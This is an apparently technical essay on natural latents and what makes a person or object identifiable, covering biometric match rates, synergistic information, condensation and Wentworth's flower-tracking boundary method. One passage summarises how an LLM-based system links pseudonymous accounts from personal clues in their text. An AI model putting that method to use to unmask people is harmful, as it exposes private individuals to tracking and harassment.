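A system that makes few false matches can still miss the right person. Neurotechnology's *IREX 10 Evaluation* (2026) gives the company's results in NIST's current iris test, where its algorithm was the most accurate in May 2026. Among 500,000 people, the algorithm ranked the right person first in 99.83% of searches with both eyes and 99.58% with one. Biometric Update's *Idemia PS hails progress of fingerprint biometrics at scale* reports an even lower miss rate for index fingerprints, 0.03% in a search of 1.6 million images.

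DNA is easier to analyse because each site in the genome has only a few possible values. An ordinary genetic test reads about 500,000 sites with three possible values each, according to *How Complex Are Individual Differences?* by the writer Gwern. If the two versions of a site are equally common, a quarter of people have two copies of one version, a quarter have two copies of the other, and half have one of each. The probability that two strangers match at that site is then 1/16 + 1/4 + 1/16 = 3/8. If people inherit the sites independently, the expected number of strangers on Earth who match a given person at 24 sites is about a half. With 50 sites, the chance that a given stranger matches is below one in a billion trillion.

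Forensic laboratories in the United States apply the same principle to 20 stretches of DNA whose lengths vary from person to person. These calculations are only for unrelated people, because close relatives share many more of the lengths and identical twins share nearly all of them.

### Movements and writing

People can also be singled out by records that don't describe their bodies. *Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues, 2013) studied 15 months of phone records from 1.5 million people in a European country. Each record gave the hour and the nearest antenna. Four randomly chosen records per person were enough to single out 95% of the people, and two were enough for more than half.

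Picking one person out of 1.5 million takes 20.5 bits, so four points supply about 5 bits each, and one point alone is far too little to identify someone. As with the coin flips, the label is redundantly encoded only if each observable is a group of points, here about four. A long phone record contains many such groups.

The four points single out a record, which may not have a name attached. To find out whose it is, someone has to know where a particular person was on four occasions. An employer or a spouse often knows this, which is why the finding matters for privacy.

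Language models have made it much easier to identify people from what they write. *Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka et al., 2026) describes a system that matches pseudonymous accounts belonging to the same person. A model extracts clues about the person from each account's text, a search finds accounts with similar clues, and a model compares the best candidates. When tuned so that 90% of its proposed matches were correct, the system found up to 68% of the true matches, while the best method without language models found almost none.

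Identifying a person from text is much less reliable than identifying them from an iris scan, and it depends mainly on personal details rather than writing style. Someone's job, home town and hobbies may each fit thousands of people but together fit only one. The system can therefore identify the person only when the text contains enough of these details.

### What a stranger's face does not reveal

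All of these methods compare a new observation with stored ones. One of Grother's conditions for a successful face search is that the right person is already in the database. The theory of natural latents needs an equivalent condition for persons.

Let X1 be a person's face and X2 the same person's voice. A long-time resident who knows everybody in town can tell from a face which of 10,000 voices to expect. A newcomer who sees the same face can guess the speaker's sex and approximate age, and so roughly how high the voice will be, but not much else. The resident has in effect a table with a row for each person, and uses the face to find the row. This table is the function f1 that gets the label from the face.

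The label is therefore redundant only for an observer who already knows the population. For a newcomer, face and voice share a few bits of information about sex, age and perhaps health, whereas for a resident the shared information includes the 13.3 bits of the label. The guarantee of translation covers two long-time residents but not a resident and a newcomer, because the latter two make different predictions about faces and voices.

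Wentworth and Lorell allow background information, which includes both the table and the chair's shape. But you can learn a chair's shape by looking around it once, and many chairs are alike. The table of persons needs a separate row for each person, and knowing 9,999 people in the town doesn't tell you what the last one sounds like.

People use location to learn which voice belongs to which face. When a stranger speaks, the voice comes from the same place as the moving lips, so a newcomer can connect the two without knowing who the stranger is. After that, either the voice or the face is enough to recognise the person. A newcomer who doesn't know the stranger's name can use a label like "the woman from the bakery", which works just as well. Once the newcomer has met everyone, these labels and the names carry the same information, like temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

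Locating a person doesn't require such a table. A hand, a face or a voice is enough for anyone to tell where a person is to within about a metre. One part of the body doesn't show the person's exact posture, because people bend. A hand reveals nothing about the angle of the knee, whereas a piece of a chair shows how the rest of the chair is positioned. The parts of the body therefore redundantly encode a person's rough location but not their full posture.

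### How much of the profile is redundant

The label contains far less information than the profile. Gwern cites an estimate by the psychologist Thomas Landauer that a person's memory gains about 1.4 billion bits over 70 years, against 33 bits for the label. A fingerprint can supply the 33 bits, but it contains none of the memories. Any further information comes from what the observer has already stored about the person. A police database may return an address and a criminal record, while a friend who recognises a face also remembers years of conversations.

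Two observers can therefore agree about who someone is but know very different things about what that person is like. In everyday speech, "identity" often means what a person is like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this characterisation, and describes it as a question about which properties someone feels make them the person they are.

Some of the profile is redundant, because human traits are correlated. Gwern collects evidence that genetic differences account for about half of the variation in an average trait, and that a small sample of Facebook posts can predict about 13% of the variation in measured IQ. For traits that follow a bell curve, a source that explains a fraction r² of the variation supplies −½ log₂(1 − r²) bits. Perfect knowledge of all the relevant genes would therefore supply about 0.5 bits about an average trait, and the Facebook posts supply 0.1 bits about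 IQ, so neither source comes close to determining the trait.

Weak redundancy fits character better. One remark reveals little about how patient someone is, but an estimate based on years of remarks hardly changes if one is left out. Private memories don't meet even this weaker condition. If a woman has never told anyone about something that happened to her as a child, and no other trace of it remains, an observer who can't examine her brain has no way to find out.

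### Whether the label explains everything that face and voice share

Mediation requires the face, voice and genome to be independent of one another once the observer knows the label. They aren't independent for an observer who knows only someone's name, because the genome reveals ancestry, which helps predict the face. Gwern adds that almost any two human traits are at least slightly correlated, so one trait can help predict another even when the name is known.

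For an observer who knows the person well, the label already accounts for ancestry, which never changes. It doesn't account for things that vary from one occasion to the next. Suppose a man has a cold on 5% of days, and both his face and his voice always show it. Even for someone who knows who he is, a hoarse voice predicts a red nose. Whether he has a cold has 0.29 bits of entropy, so the label leaves 0.29 bits of correlation between his face and voice unexplained.

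Age matters more if the observations come from unknown dates. Suppose a photograph and a voice recording of a woman come from the same day, which could be any day in 50 years of her adult life. If her age can be estimated from each with a standard error of 5 years, someone who has seen the photograph can predict the age estimated from the recording with a standard error of 5 × √2, or about 7 years. A normal distribution with that standard deviation has the same entropy as a uniform one over 29 years. The photograph therefore provides log₂(50 / 29), or roughly 0.8 bits, of information about the recording that her name does not.

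One remedy is to treat age and health as background, like the chair's temperature. Another is to include them in the latent, but this weakens the redundancy, because a face reveals age only approximately. Choosing the cell width for the chair's position involves the same trade-off.

The circumstances of an observation can also cause channels to fail together. With one eye, Neurotechnology's algorithm fails to rank the right person first in 0.42% of searches. If the two eyes failed independently, both would fail in about 0.002% of searches. The actual rate with both eyes is 0.17%, roughly a hundred times higher. NIST attributes this to the camera photographing both eyes at almost the same instant, so that a blink or head movement spoils both images.

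The inequality for approximate latents bounds the effect of these errors. Suppose another observer explains how faces and voices go together without using names, and leaves about 1.1 bits of correlation unexplained, the amount contributed by the cold and the age together. In the town, the face and the voice each leave 0.01 bits of doubt about the label, so that observer's variables can leave at most 1.1 + 2 × 0.01, or about 1.1, of the label's 13.3 bits undetermined, and must therefore contain most of the information about who is who.

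For the whole world, the same calculation gives a bound of 1.1 + 2 × 13, or about 27 bits out of 33, which guarantees almost nothing. Grouping the observables helps here too. Suppose one observable combines the face and a fingerprint, the other combines the voice and an iris, and each of the four wrongly matches one stranger in a million. If the errors within each group are independent, only one stranger in a trillion matches both tests in a group. The doubt then falls to about 0.01 bits, and the bound returns to about 1.1 bits.

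### Identical twins

Identical twins have nearly the same face and nearly the same genome, so errors in identifying them by face and by DNA are not independent. If a face recognition system confuses the twins, a standard DNA profile can't tell them apart either. Both tests narrow the search to the same pair and leave 1 bit of uncertainty about which twin it is.

About 0.7% of people in the United States are identical twins, according to Grother. A twin's face leaves 1 bit of doubt about which twin it is, but averaged over the population this adds only 0.007 bits to the redundancy error. The label is still almost perfectly redundant by this measure, even though the face doesn't determine it for about one person in 140. A low average error therefore doesn't guarantee that an observer can identify a given person.

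When one kind of observation fails to identify a person, another can still work. The FBI has collected data from twins at an annual festival in Ohio for more than 15 years. Identity Week's *FBI evaluates next gen AI biometrics through long term twins research* reports that face recognition has extreme difficulty telling twins apart, but their fingerprints and irises remain distinct. Chance events in the womb influence both, so even twins with the same genes have different patterns.

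Even irises are not completely independent between twins. NIST tests iris algorithms on 5,078 images from 691 twins, and notes that Daugman and colleagues found a small but real correlation between twins' irises when using the traditional code. At a meeting in 2023, Daugman said the correlation is much stronger for at least some of the newer deep-learning methods. Whether two channels are independent therefore depends partly on how an observer processes them.

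For identical twins, strict redundancy fails because neither the face nor the DNA profile is enough alone. Weak redundancy still holds if both fingerprints and irises are available, since either can identify the twin without the other. Location also helps, because someone who has watched both twins continuously since breakfast knows which one is in the kitchen. A perfect duplicate of a person would be a harder case, because no bodily test could distinguish the two.

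### Neurons that respond to one person

Some cells in the human brain respond as though they encode a person's identity. In *Invariant Visual Representation by Single Neurons in the Human Brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) recorded from epilepsy patients whose doctors had implanted electrodes in their brains to locate the source of their seizures. One neuron responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, including some in a mask as Catwoman, to a drawing of her, and to her written name, but not to most other people. The photographs and the name share no visual features, so the cell's response must depend on what the patient had learned about her.

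A second study, *Explicit Encoding of Multimodal Percepts by Single Neurons in the Human Brain* (Quian Quiroga, Kraskov and colleagues, 2009), extended the result to sound. Some neurons responded to pictures of a person, to the person's written name and to the spoken name. A computer spoke the names, so the study didn't test whether these neurons respond to the person's own voice.

We would expect these "concept cells" if brains keep a variable for who someone is and can work it out from many kinds of input. They also fit the condition about a known population, since a written name can only activate the right cell in a patient who already knows whose name it is. But the recordings provide little evidence about mediation, because the experiments didn't test whether the brain treats face and voice as independent once it has recognised the person.

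Many cells must respond to each person, rather than one dedicated cell, because an electrode would be extremely unlikely to hit the only cell for Halle Berry. Each cell also probably responds to many people and things. The researchers could show a patient only about a hundred pictures in a session, and a cell that responds to one picture in a hundred would probably respond to dozens of the thousands of people and things the patient knows.

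Later work showed that what a cell responds to can change quickly. Ison, Quian Quiroga and Fried (2015), in *Rapid Encoding of New Memories by Individual Neurons in the Human Brain*, showed patients composite pictures of a person at a famous landmark. After the patients learned the pairing, some cells that had responded to the person but not the landmark began to respond to both. Activity in such a cell no longer reveals whether the patient is looking at the person or the place. If the brain has a variable that identifies exactly who someone is, it is probably in the combined activity of many cells rather than in any single cell.

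## The objection that some information exists only in the parts together

If the brain encodes a person's identity only in the combined activity of many cells, then the person can't be identified from any single cell, and identity isn't redundant over cells. A reader of the essays on natural latents raised the same difficulty about atoms. A single atom isn't enough to tell that it belongs to a dog, since a carbon atom in exactly the same state could be part of a cat or an elephant. So if the observables are atoms, "this is a dog" isn't redundant, although dogs are one of Wentworth and Lorell's main examples.

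Synergistic information is information that several observables carry together and none carries alone. Griffith (2014) distinguishes it from redundant information and from unique information, which only one variable carries. The simplest example is the exclusive-or of two random bits, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. Knowing only one of the bits gives no information about the result.

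A parity bit extends this to n random bits by recording whether the number of ones is odd or even. Someone who has seen n − 1 of the bits still has a full bit of uncertainty about the parity, because the remaining bit can change it. Parity therefore fails even weak redundancy. It also fails mediation, because the bits are independent until someone learns the parity, and then any n − 1 of them determine the other. *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 1* points out that knowing synergistic information creates correlations among the parts, whereas knowing a natural latent removes them.

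This is consistent with the central theorem. Random bits share no information, so their only natural latent is a constant, and two minds can predict the bits equally well even if only one works out their parity. The objection is that many ordinary concepts may resemble parity, in which case the theory gives no reason to expect other minds to share them.

The reader's mechanical example was a precisely built nanomachine, in which the position of one arm may be compatible with several states of the whole machine. The same is true of a digger that runs on two tracks. It drives straight when both tracks run in the same direction and turns on the spot when they run in opposite directions. If all four combinations of track directions are equally likely, someone who watches only the left track has one bit of uncertainty about whether the digger is driving straight or turning, however closely they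 look.

### A body has no single pose

A person's body is like the digger. Each rigid segment has its own pose, so one part shows roughly where the person is but not their posture. Whether someone's hands are touching depends on where both hands are, so an observer who can see only one hand often can't tell.

Even the body's rough position is a weaker natural latent than the chair's position. Suppose a hand and a foot each indicate where the middle of the body is along a 100-metre street, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 30 cm. If the street is divided into 90 cm cells, each cell is three times as wide as that standard deviation, as with the chair's 0.3 mm cells, so the redundancy error is again about 0.87 bits and the mediation error about 0.15 bits. But the body's position holds only log₂(100 / 0.9), or 6.8 bits, compared with 15 for the chair's. A hand therefore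 leaves about 13% of that information undetermined, compared with 6% for a patch of the chair.

This calculation assumes that hands and feet move independently around the middle of the body. That isn't true when someone walks, because each arm swings forward with the opposite leg. The phase of the stride then belongs in the latent too, and it can be inferred from almost any limb. When the same person stops to cook dinner, there is no stride to infer. The variables that the parts of a body share therefore depend on what the person is doing.

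Neighbouring parts are harder to account for. A hand and a forearm both show where the wrist is to within millimetres, and the body's rough position doesn't explain this agreement. A latent that included the wrist's exact position would explain it, but nobody could work out that position from a foot.

Recognising whose body it is can also fail because of a shortage of information rather than synergy. A small patch of forearm skin may show only a colour and texture that one person in ten has, which supplies about 3 of the 33 bits needed to pick someone out of the world's population. Ten more patches from the same arm add little, since they mostly repeat the same 3 bits. The shortage depends on the observer's instruments, because a laboratory could recover the person's genome from the same patch.

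### Larger pieces

One reply is to use larger pieces as the observables, as Wentworth and Lorell do with rolls of a die. This works whenever weak evidence adds up. Suppose an animal is equally likely to be a dog or a cat, and each tiny patch of it shows some feature with a probability of 55% for a dog and 45% for a cat. One patch supplies only 0.007 bits about which animal it is, but about 540 patches identify the animal correctly 99% of the time if they are independent given the kind of animal. A million such patches can be divided into more than 1,800 separate groups of that size. The reader who raised the objection conceded that even a small piece of an animal carries some information, since a point near the edge of a fixed box is more likely to contain flesh if the animal inside is an elephant. Dogs are therefore much less like parity than the example of a single atom suggests.

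How large a piece an observer needs depends on where it comes from. A DNA fragment with very few atoms can identify a dog, while a much larger region inside its stomach may not. The arrangement of the piece also matters. A short continuous passage reveals a book's topic better than the same number of letters picked at random throughout it.

For the digger, the opposite is true. You can't tell from the whole left track whether the digger is turning, but you can from one link of each track. *Research directions in condensation*, an essay on a related theory of concepts, gives a similar example in which the latent is the shape of a coloured region. Points scattered over the scene reveal more about the shape than the same number of points close together. Using larger pieces therefore requires a rule about which parts to combine, and no single rule suits both the book and the digger.

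### Small random samples

Wentworth agreed with the reader that strong redundancy is too demanding for most everyday concepts. Weak redundancy is too lenient, because people can still recognise a dog when far more than one of its atoms is missing. Wentworth suggested an intermediate condition, that most random samples of about 2% of the atoms are enough to recognise the dog. Wentworth hoped to prove that such a latent also makes the atoms nearly independent in some suitable sense, with an error that shrinks as the required percentage does.

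The digger meets this condition. Suppose each of its two tracks has 50 links, and the observables are the motions of all 100 links. Two random links come from the same track about half the time, so a 2% sample is too small. But ten random links all come from the same track only about once in 840 draws. Almost any 10% sample is therefore enough to work out which direction each track is moving, and so whether the digger is driving or turning.

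Wentworth also conceded that the simplest version of the proposal fails for an exclusive-or construction in which information can be recovered from any 2% of the variables, but none of it from any smaller set. Wentworth suggested that limiting the variables' size might rule out this construction, since it seems to need variables with exponentially large entropy.

A standard method in cryptography suggests that a size limit won't be enough. In Shamir's scheme for sharing a secret, any k of n shares reveal the secret and any k − 1 reveal nothing. For k = 2, the secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each share is another point on the line. Two points determine the line, while one point leaves every height possible. Curves with more coefficients require more points. If any 200 of 10,000 shares are enough to recover the secret, each share needs only 14 bits,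 because the scheme needs slightly more values than shares and 14 bits allow 16,384 values.

The secret isn't a mediator, because anyone who knows it and 199 of the shares can calculate all the other shares. So even with small variables, a latent recoverable from any 2% of the parts may leave the parts strongly correlated.

The guarantee of translation still holds despite this problem if mediation is a separate requirement. Suppose Alice's latent makes all the parts independent and anyone can recover Bob's latent from most samples of 2% of the parts. If we treat two of these samples with no parts in common as two large observables, Alice's latent mediates between them and each reveals Bob's latent. By the central theorem, Alice's latent then determines Bob's, at least approximately. This reasoning doesn't apply to parity, because two samples with no bits in common can't both contain every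 bit.

A random 2% of the atoms in a human body includes vast numbers from every finger, and so reveals the whole posture. Mediation is harder to satisfy, because neighbouring atoms affect each other directly, so knowing the posture doesn't make two such samples independent. If each atom has 12 close neighbours, the chance that an atom in one sample has at least one neighbour in the other is 1 − 0.98¹², or about 22%. With samples of 0.01%, the chance falls to about 0.1%, which helps explain why Wentworth expected smaller percentages to work better.

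Real observers also don't see random samples. Two people on opposite sides of a man see different halves of his surface, and he may be holding something behind his back that only one can see. The guarantee would then cover his rough position and perhaps his stride, but not his full posture.

### Concepts built in levels

*Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 1* proposes combining synergy and redundancy at different levels. The shape of a dog's skull is synergistic information about many atoms, because it depends on how they are arranged. But the skull's shape alone is enough to identify the animal, and so is a DNA string or a bark. The concept is then redundant over large features, each of which is synergistic over smaller parts. Faces and irises identify people in the same way.

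The essay adds that this redundancy depends on what an observer assumes. A dog's head is enough to identify a dog only if the thing is an ordinary animal. If it might be a statue or a laboratory-made chimera, the observer has to check nearly all the features. Similarly, a face identifies a person only if the observer can rule out a photograph or a mask.

*Emergence as the conversion of information* (2021) gives some independent support for the idea that the type of information can change with the level of description. It studies Boolean networks, in which each part is either on or off, and presents evidence that describing such a network at a larger scale can convert one type of information into another. The larger scale may therefore contain more of a given type than the smaller one does.

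But moving up a level doesn't always remove synergy. If we describe the digger by its two tracks instead of its 100 links, each track becomes a single variable with two values, and whether the digger is turning is still the exclusive-or of the two variables.

The essay's procedure is also impractical, as the essay acknowledges, because it examines every subset of the parts, and an object with 100 parts has about 10³⁰ subsets. The procedure also counts some information twice. Two random bits have 2 bits of entropy, but a description that lists both bits and their exclusive-or takes 3. The essay offers only a tentative fix for the double counting.

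Condensation, Sam Eisenstat's theory of concepts, handles levels by allowing a separate latent for each group of observables. A body could have one latent for its rough position, another for what all the parts of an arm share, and another for the wrist position that the hand and forearm share. *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* proves that the agreement theorem for natural latents is a special case of the one for condensation. It also shows that a group of observables has an ordinary natural latent when its smaller subgroups share almost nothing beyond what the whole group shares. The pieces of a rigid chair nearly meet this condition, but the parts of a body do not.

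*Research directions in condensation* comes closer to the condition Wentworth wanted. It requires that a latent can be recovered from any large enough set of the observables it affects. In its example, each observation is the sum of two rolls from a collection of biased dice. Many sums together reveal the bias of a die, though no single sum does. If two models of the same observables meet this and some further conditions, and different latents affect sufficiently different groups of observables, then the models' latents match one to one.

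That last requirement is hard for bodies to meet. The essay's example is a tree, with one latent for its approximate position and others for its branches. An observer who looks at enough places should be able to locate the tree without looking at any particular branch. This works well if the branches are much smaller than the tree. But a leg is about a sixth of a person's mass, so an observer who hasn't seen it lacks a good deal of information about where the rest of the body is and how it is balanced.

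Without this separation, the result is weaker, but each latent in one model is still a function of a few latents in the other. If Alice thinks an arm ends at the wrist and Bob thinks it ends at the fingertips, they could still translate, but not word for word. The essay calls its current examples somewhat artificial and asks for better ones.

### The same body at different times

Another reply is to treat the states of the whole object at different times as the observables. Any one frame of a film is enough to show that the animal is a dog, so the kind of animal is redundant over frames even though it isn't redundant over atoms. The reader who raised the objection had considered this reply but found it unambitious, because many concepts seem to describe how a thing's parts work together at one moment.

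When the reply is applied to a jointed body, the latent variable is something like the chair's geometry. Bone lengths and joint positions stay nearly the same from week to week, while posture changes constantly. An observer who knows where the joints are can estimate the lengths from one complete view. Someone who has never seen such a body can't tell from a single posture where it bends, so for them each observable has to be a short film of the body moving.

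This reply helps explain what lasts, but not the posture itself. Whether the digger was turning on Monday is no evidence of whether it is turning a month later, so this information isn't redundant over time either. The reply also assumes that both states belong to the same object, which a theory of persistence has to explain.

### One dog and dogs in general

A comment on *The Plan − 2025 Update* (John Wentworth, 2025) complains that the theory lumps particular objects, such as a specific rigid body, together with kinds that many objects belong to, such as "tree". Linguists treat this distinction as elementary.

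The theory can express the difference, as it does for adjectives and nouns, by taking either the parts of one dog or large groups of dogs as the observables. But it gives no rule for which groups to consider. Another reader pointed out that grey dogs with three legs share everything that dogs in general share, and more, so they have a natural latent of their own. Just 20 dogs can form more than a million groups, and a mind can't keep a concept for each.

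*Synthesizing Standalone World-Models* instead treats "this specific dog" as redundant over the dog's features and "the concept of a dog" as synergistic over them. The concept is synergistic because only a nearly complete list of features distinguishes real dogs from every other possible thing. On this view, the objection applies more strongly to kinds than to individuals.

Definitions of kinds have also been called circular, an objection Wentworth answered by pointing to clustering algorithms. A fuller answer treats the definition as two equations with two unknowns: which things are dogs and what dogs are like. If the second equation only rewrites the first, the two don't determine the unknowns, and the definition is empty. Otherwise, they usually have a small number of separate solutions.

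For example, suppose six animals weigh 3, 4, 5, 20, 25 and 30 kg, and someone guesses that there are two groups with typical weights of 3 and 4 kg. Assigning each animal to the nearer value puts the 3 kg animal in one group and the other five in the second, whose average is 16.8 kg. Repeating the assignment with 3 and 16.8 kg puts the three lightest animals in one group and the three heaviest in the other, with averages of 4 and 25 kg. Further rounds change nothing. The bad first guess didn't affect the result because the weights fall into two groups.

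This is a good answer for kinds, but a similar circularity arises for individuals. To take a random 2% of a dog's atoms, someone must already know which atoms belong to the dog. *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models* describes a 100-by-100 grid in which only eight adjacent cells, forming some shape, are switched on. A random 2% of the whole grid contains an average of 0.16 switched-on cells, so it almost never reveals the shape.

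Ullman's test of which points move rigidly together can pick out a chair that people carry around, but it would divide a person into segments such as a forearm and a shin. Recovering the whole person requires another rule that joins segments that move differently but never separate.

### What the theory still lacks

*Natural Abstractions*, a long review of Wentworth's earlier work by Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan, separates the hypothesis that many minds learn similar concepts from the hypothesis that redundant information describes those concepts mathematically. Synergy counts against the second hypothesis but not necessarily the first. People everywhere could learn to distinguish a digger that is turning from one that is driving, even if redundancy isn't the reason.

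In response to their criticism, Wentworth agreed that several key claims lacked theoretical support. One was the assumption that the information distant parts share can be summarised in a few numbers. Six numbers are enough to describe a chair's pose. Describing a body's pose takes more, and how many depends on what the person is doing.

Another critic objected that one of the early theorems required infinitely many variables, whereas the world contains only finitely many windows. Wentworth and Lorell's later theorem avoids this problem because it applies to as few as two observables and has explicit error bounds. But it assumes mediation, so it doesn't explain why the parts of a body should be independent given anything simpler than a full description.

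In the 2025 update, Wentworth lists further things that natural latents don't provide. They identify which information matters but not how to represent it. They may show which variables belong in a law but not the law itself, so they could pick out the angles of an elbow and a shoulder without showing how one limits the other. They also don't provide a way to fill in details. Someone who knew a man's identity and posture exactly still wouldn't know how to generate a realistic patch of his skin, because the patch has to fit the skin around it. Wentworth also wants to know why people describe so many systems with diagrams of boxes joined by lines, as in an electrical circuit. A drawing of bones connected at joints is a similar diagram.

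A theorem could settle the objection if it specified which samples of an object's parts must be sufficient, allowed neighbouring parts to affect each other, and still guaranteed that any two minds' latents match. The results on condensation come closest so far, but nobody has applied them to a realistic body.

Someone could also record a person's movements for a few weeks, divide the body into segments, and calculate the mediation and redundancy errors of several candidate latent variables, such as rough position, position plus the phase of the stride, and full posture. If every candidate left large errors relative to the information the segments share, then by the theory's standard each bone would be an object but the body would not.

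## The view that an object is a boundary that lets little information out

Sampling a dog's atoms requires knowing which atoms belong to the dog. Wentworth worked on a version of this problem in *Pointing to a Flower* (2020), which he wrote before the first essays on natural latents. He imagines a computer simulating a garden molecule by molecule. A user draws a boundary around one flower at the start, and a program then has to track the flower by itself, so that at any moment it can list the particles inside the flower or draw the flower without its background.

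This is hard because the flower moves, blooms and wilts, exchanges molecules with its surroundings, and may stand among others that look just like it. The program may report an error once the flower has rotted away. Wentworth rejects six simple definitions:

| The flower is ... | Counterexample |
|---|---|
| the molecules inside the boundary at the start | Most of them leave and others take their place |
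| whatever is inside the original boundary later on | The flower may move |
| whatever looks like the flower did at the start | The flower blooms or wilts, and others may look like it |
| an instance of a recurring pattern | There may be no other flowers |
| a continuous region of high density | Someone may dunk the flower in a bucket of water |
| cells with the flower's DNA, and anything within a few microns of them | A microscopist may expand the flower until its cells burst, and it is still the same flower |

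The definition based on DNA also can't distinguish between plants that are clones of each other, and it doesn't apply to a chair.

### What has to be remembered about the inside

In his own proposal, Wentworth sorts the variables of the simulation into three groups. X is everything inside the boundary, Y is everything far away, and Z is everything in between. Noise in Z wipes out most of the detail in X before it can affect Y. The summary f(X) contains what remains, which is all the information in X that helps predict Y. The boundary runs through time as well as space, so it marks out a region at every moment. Wentworth proposes choosing a boundary for which f(X) is locally smallest, meaning that slight changes to the boundary would make f(X) larger.

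In the later theory's terms, f(X) mediates between the flower and distant things. If the distant things also reveal f(X), it is a natural latent, and the method amounts to looking for the boundary with the smallest natural latent across it.

Suppose a flower's shape, colour and position take 1,000 bits to describe, and the arrangement of its cells takes another million. The shape and colour affect air currents, insects and the image in an onlooker's eye, so the summary has to include them wherever the boundary goes. The arrangement of the cells barely affects anything three metres away. A boundary that follows the flower therefore needs a summary of only about 1,000 bits.

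Now suppose that someone carries the potted flower across the garden on Monday night while the boundary stays behind. On Tuesday the flower counts as something far away. Its cells have nearly the same arrangement as on Monday, so Monday's arrangement helps to predict something far away, and the summary has to include it. The summary then takes about 1,001,000 bits. Even if the boundary follows the flower but leaves out 1% of its cells, the summary needs an extra 10,000 bits, which makes it eleven times as large as it would be if the boundary included every cell.

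The same reasoning gives the flower a lifespan. A boundary that ends on Monday night lets out as much information as one that stays behind, because the flower still exists on Tuesday. Once the flower has rotted and its remains have scattered, hardly any of the arrangement is left to predict, so the boundary can end without letting much information out.

The minimum has to be local because a boundary around the entire garden leaves nothing outside to predict and so needs no summary. The method also does not determine the flower's exact edge. Including a centimetre of air around the flower hardly changes the summary, since air has no lasting arrangement.

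A boundary that follows every particle that has ever touched the flower might allow a smaller summary than the right boundary does. To address this, Wentworth adds the length of the boundary's description to the size of the summary. Microwaves raise a similar worry, because they could carry details of the flower's interior out of the garden. Wentworth replies that the programmer can count microwaves as part of Z. Unless someone has set up an instrument to detect them, those details are lost in noise when the microwaves hit something else.

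People can recognise a flower without knowing how its cells are arranged. The method still works, because it only requires them to believe that the cells have a lasting arrangement. Someone who looks at the same flower on two days does expect its veins to branch the same way on both.

### Petals, half-flowers and cubic metres of air

One reader pointed out that a petal is an object too, and asked how the program could identify the whole flower as the object the user meant. Wentworth expects the petal to have its own local minimum. The user's starting boundary determines which of the two minima the program finds, and it needn't be exact because the program can move it to the nearest one.

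The reader also noted that people can refer to "this cubic metre of air". Wentworth agrees, but denies that the phrase picks out a lasting object. Five minutes later, "the same" cubic metre could mean the same place, the same molecules or a region that has drifted with the wind. Similarly, people can describe the north half of a flower, but Wentworth doesn't expect it to have a local minimum, which would explain why no culture seems to have a word for it. A culture might invent one if the north half got more sun, because the boundaries that matter depend partly on what people want to predict.

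If this is right, the method improves on the account of rigid objects, under which half a chair also counts as an object because it has a lasting shape and a shared pose, just as the whole chair does. Nobody has calculated the summaries for a flower and half a flower, but they would plausibly differ, because a petal joins the flower at a narrow base, where few veins cross the boundary, while a cut through the middle crosses many.

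Other examples are harder for the proposal. The seat of a chair moulded from one piece of plastic has no obvious boundary, yet everyone knows where it is. Wentworth tentatively answers that people define the seat relative to the chair and keep track of the chair. Another suggested example was the flower minus one particular cell. Wentworth accepted it as a well-defined object because people could keep track of it once someone had pointed it out. This is a large concession, because a flower with ten million cells has ten million such near-copies, and the method doesn't explain why people have a concept of the flower but not of these.

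Another objection was that brains recognise objects as recurring patterns, so a method based on hidden structure is unlikely to give the same answers. Wentworth replied that lasting hidden structure causes the patterns. This reply is reasonable for flowers, but not for words such as "grammar" or "emotion", which refer to patterns with no underlying cells.

### Waves and worlds without chance

The method measures what helps an observer predict. An observer who knew every molecule and law of a deterministic world would have nothing left to learn, so the summary would be empty for every boundary. Wentworth thinks even this observer should be able to use the concept of a flower. The suggested fix is to require the summary to predict what *would* happen to distant things if someone changed something inside the boundary. Wentworth expects chaos to wipe out the effects of most small changes, as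 noise does in the original version, but calls this argument hand-wavy.

Wentworth neither formalised nor ran the method, but proposed a wave as an easy first test. A wave has most of the features that make the flower difficult: water passes through it, it moves and changes shape, and it may have lookalikes. But a smooth wave has almost no hidden arrangement. Its height, length and speed affect distant things, so the summary has to include them whether or not the boundary follows the wave. The argument about cells therefore gives little reason to expect the method to succeed on a smooth wave, and failure there would be weak evidence about whether it works on flowers.

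Judging by their titles, none of the later posts listed as linking to the essay formalizes or tests it. The most similar formal work seems to be a theory of individuals in cellular automata, which are grids of cells that all change according to one fixed rule. In *Individuality from information and intervention*, Doubrovinski (2026) compares a region of the grid at one step with a region at the next, and measures the difference as the length, in bits, of the shortest program that can compute either region's contents from the other's. A series of regions in which this length is short at every step is a candidate for one lasting individual.

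Doubrovinski proves that requiring each step in a series to lose little information is enough to locate complex objects but not simple ones. If the original pattern is simple, such a series can run anywhere, even through empty space. If the pattern contains a million incompressible bits, and each step may lose at most 1,000 of them, the series needs at least about 1,000 steps to reach empty space. For much the same reason, a flower with millions of cells should be easier to follow than a smooth wave.

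The theory also uses interventions, as Wentworth had suggested for a deterministic world. We suppose that the contents of a region are changed, then work out where the change could be detected later. This can distinguish two exact copies of a pattern, because changing one need not affect the other. The theory's theorems are about very simple worlds, and tracking a flower through a garden is still an unsolved problem.

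### Information carried from the past into the future

Biologists have a related problem, because ant colonies, viruses and microbial mats don't have the clear edges of a dog. Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020), in *The information theory of individuality*, propose that an individual is a collection of things that carries information from its past into its future. Their formulas use mutual information, written I(X; Y), which is the amount by which learning X reduces the uncertainty about Y. If Sₙ is the state of the system at step n and Eₙ is the state of its environment, the three measures are:

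- **Organismal individuality:** A* = I(Sₙ₊₁; Sₙ), how well the system's present state predicts its next one.
- **Colonial individuality:** A = I(Sₙ₊₁; Sₙ | Eₙ), how much the system's present state adds for someone who already knows the environment.
- **Environmental determination:** nC = I(Sₙ₊₁; Eₙ | Sₙ), how much the environment adds for someone who already knows the system.

Four toy cases show how the measures differ. The system and the environment are each one bit, equally likely to start as 0 or 1.

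| How the system gets its next bit | A* | A | nC |
|---|---|---|---|
| It keeps its own bit, which is unrelated to the environment | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| It copies a fresh random bit from the environment | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| It keeps its bit, which always matches an unchanging environment | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| It takes the exclusive-or of its own bit and a fresh random bit from the environment | 0 | 1 | 1 |

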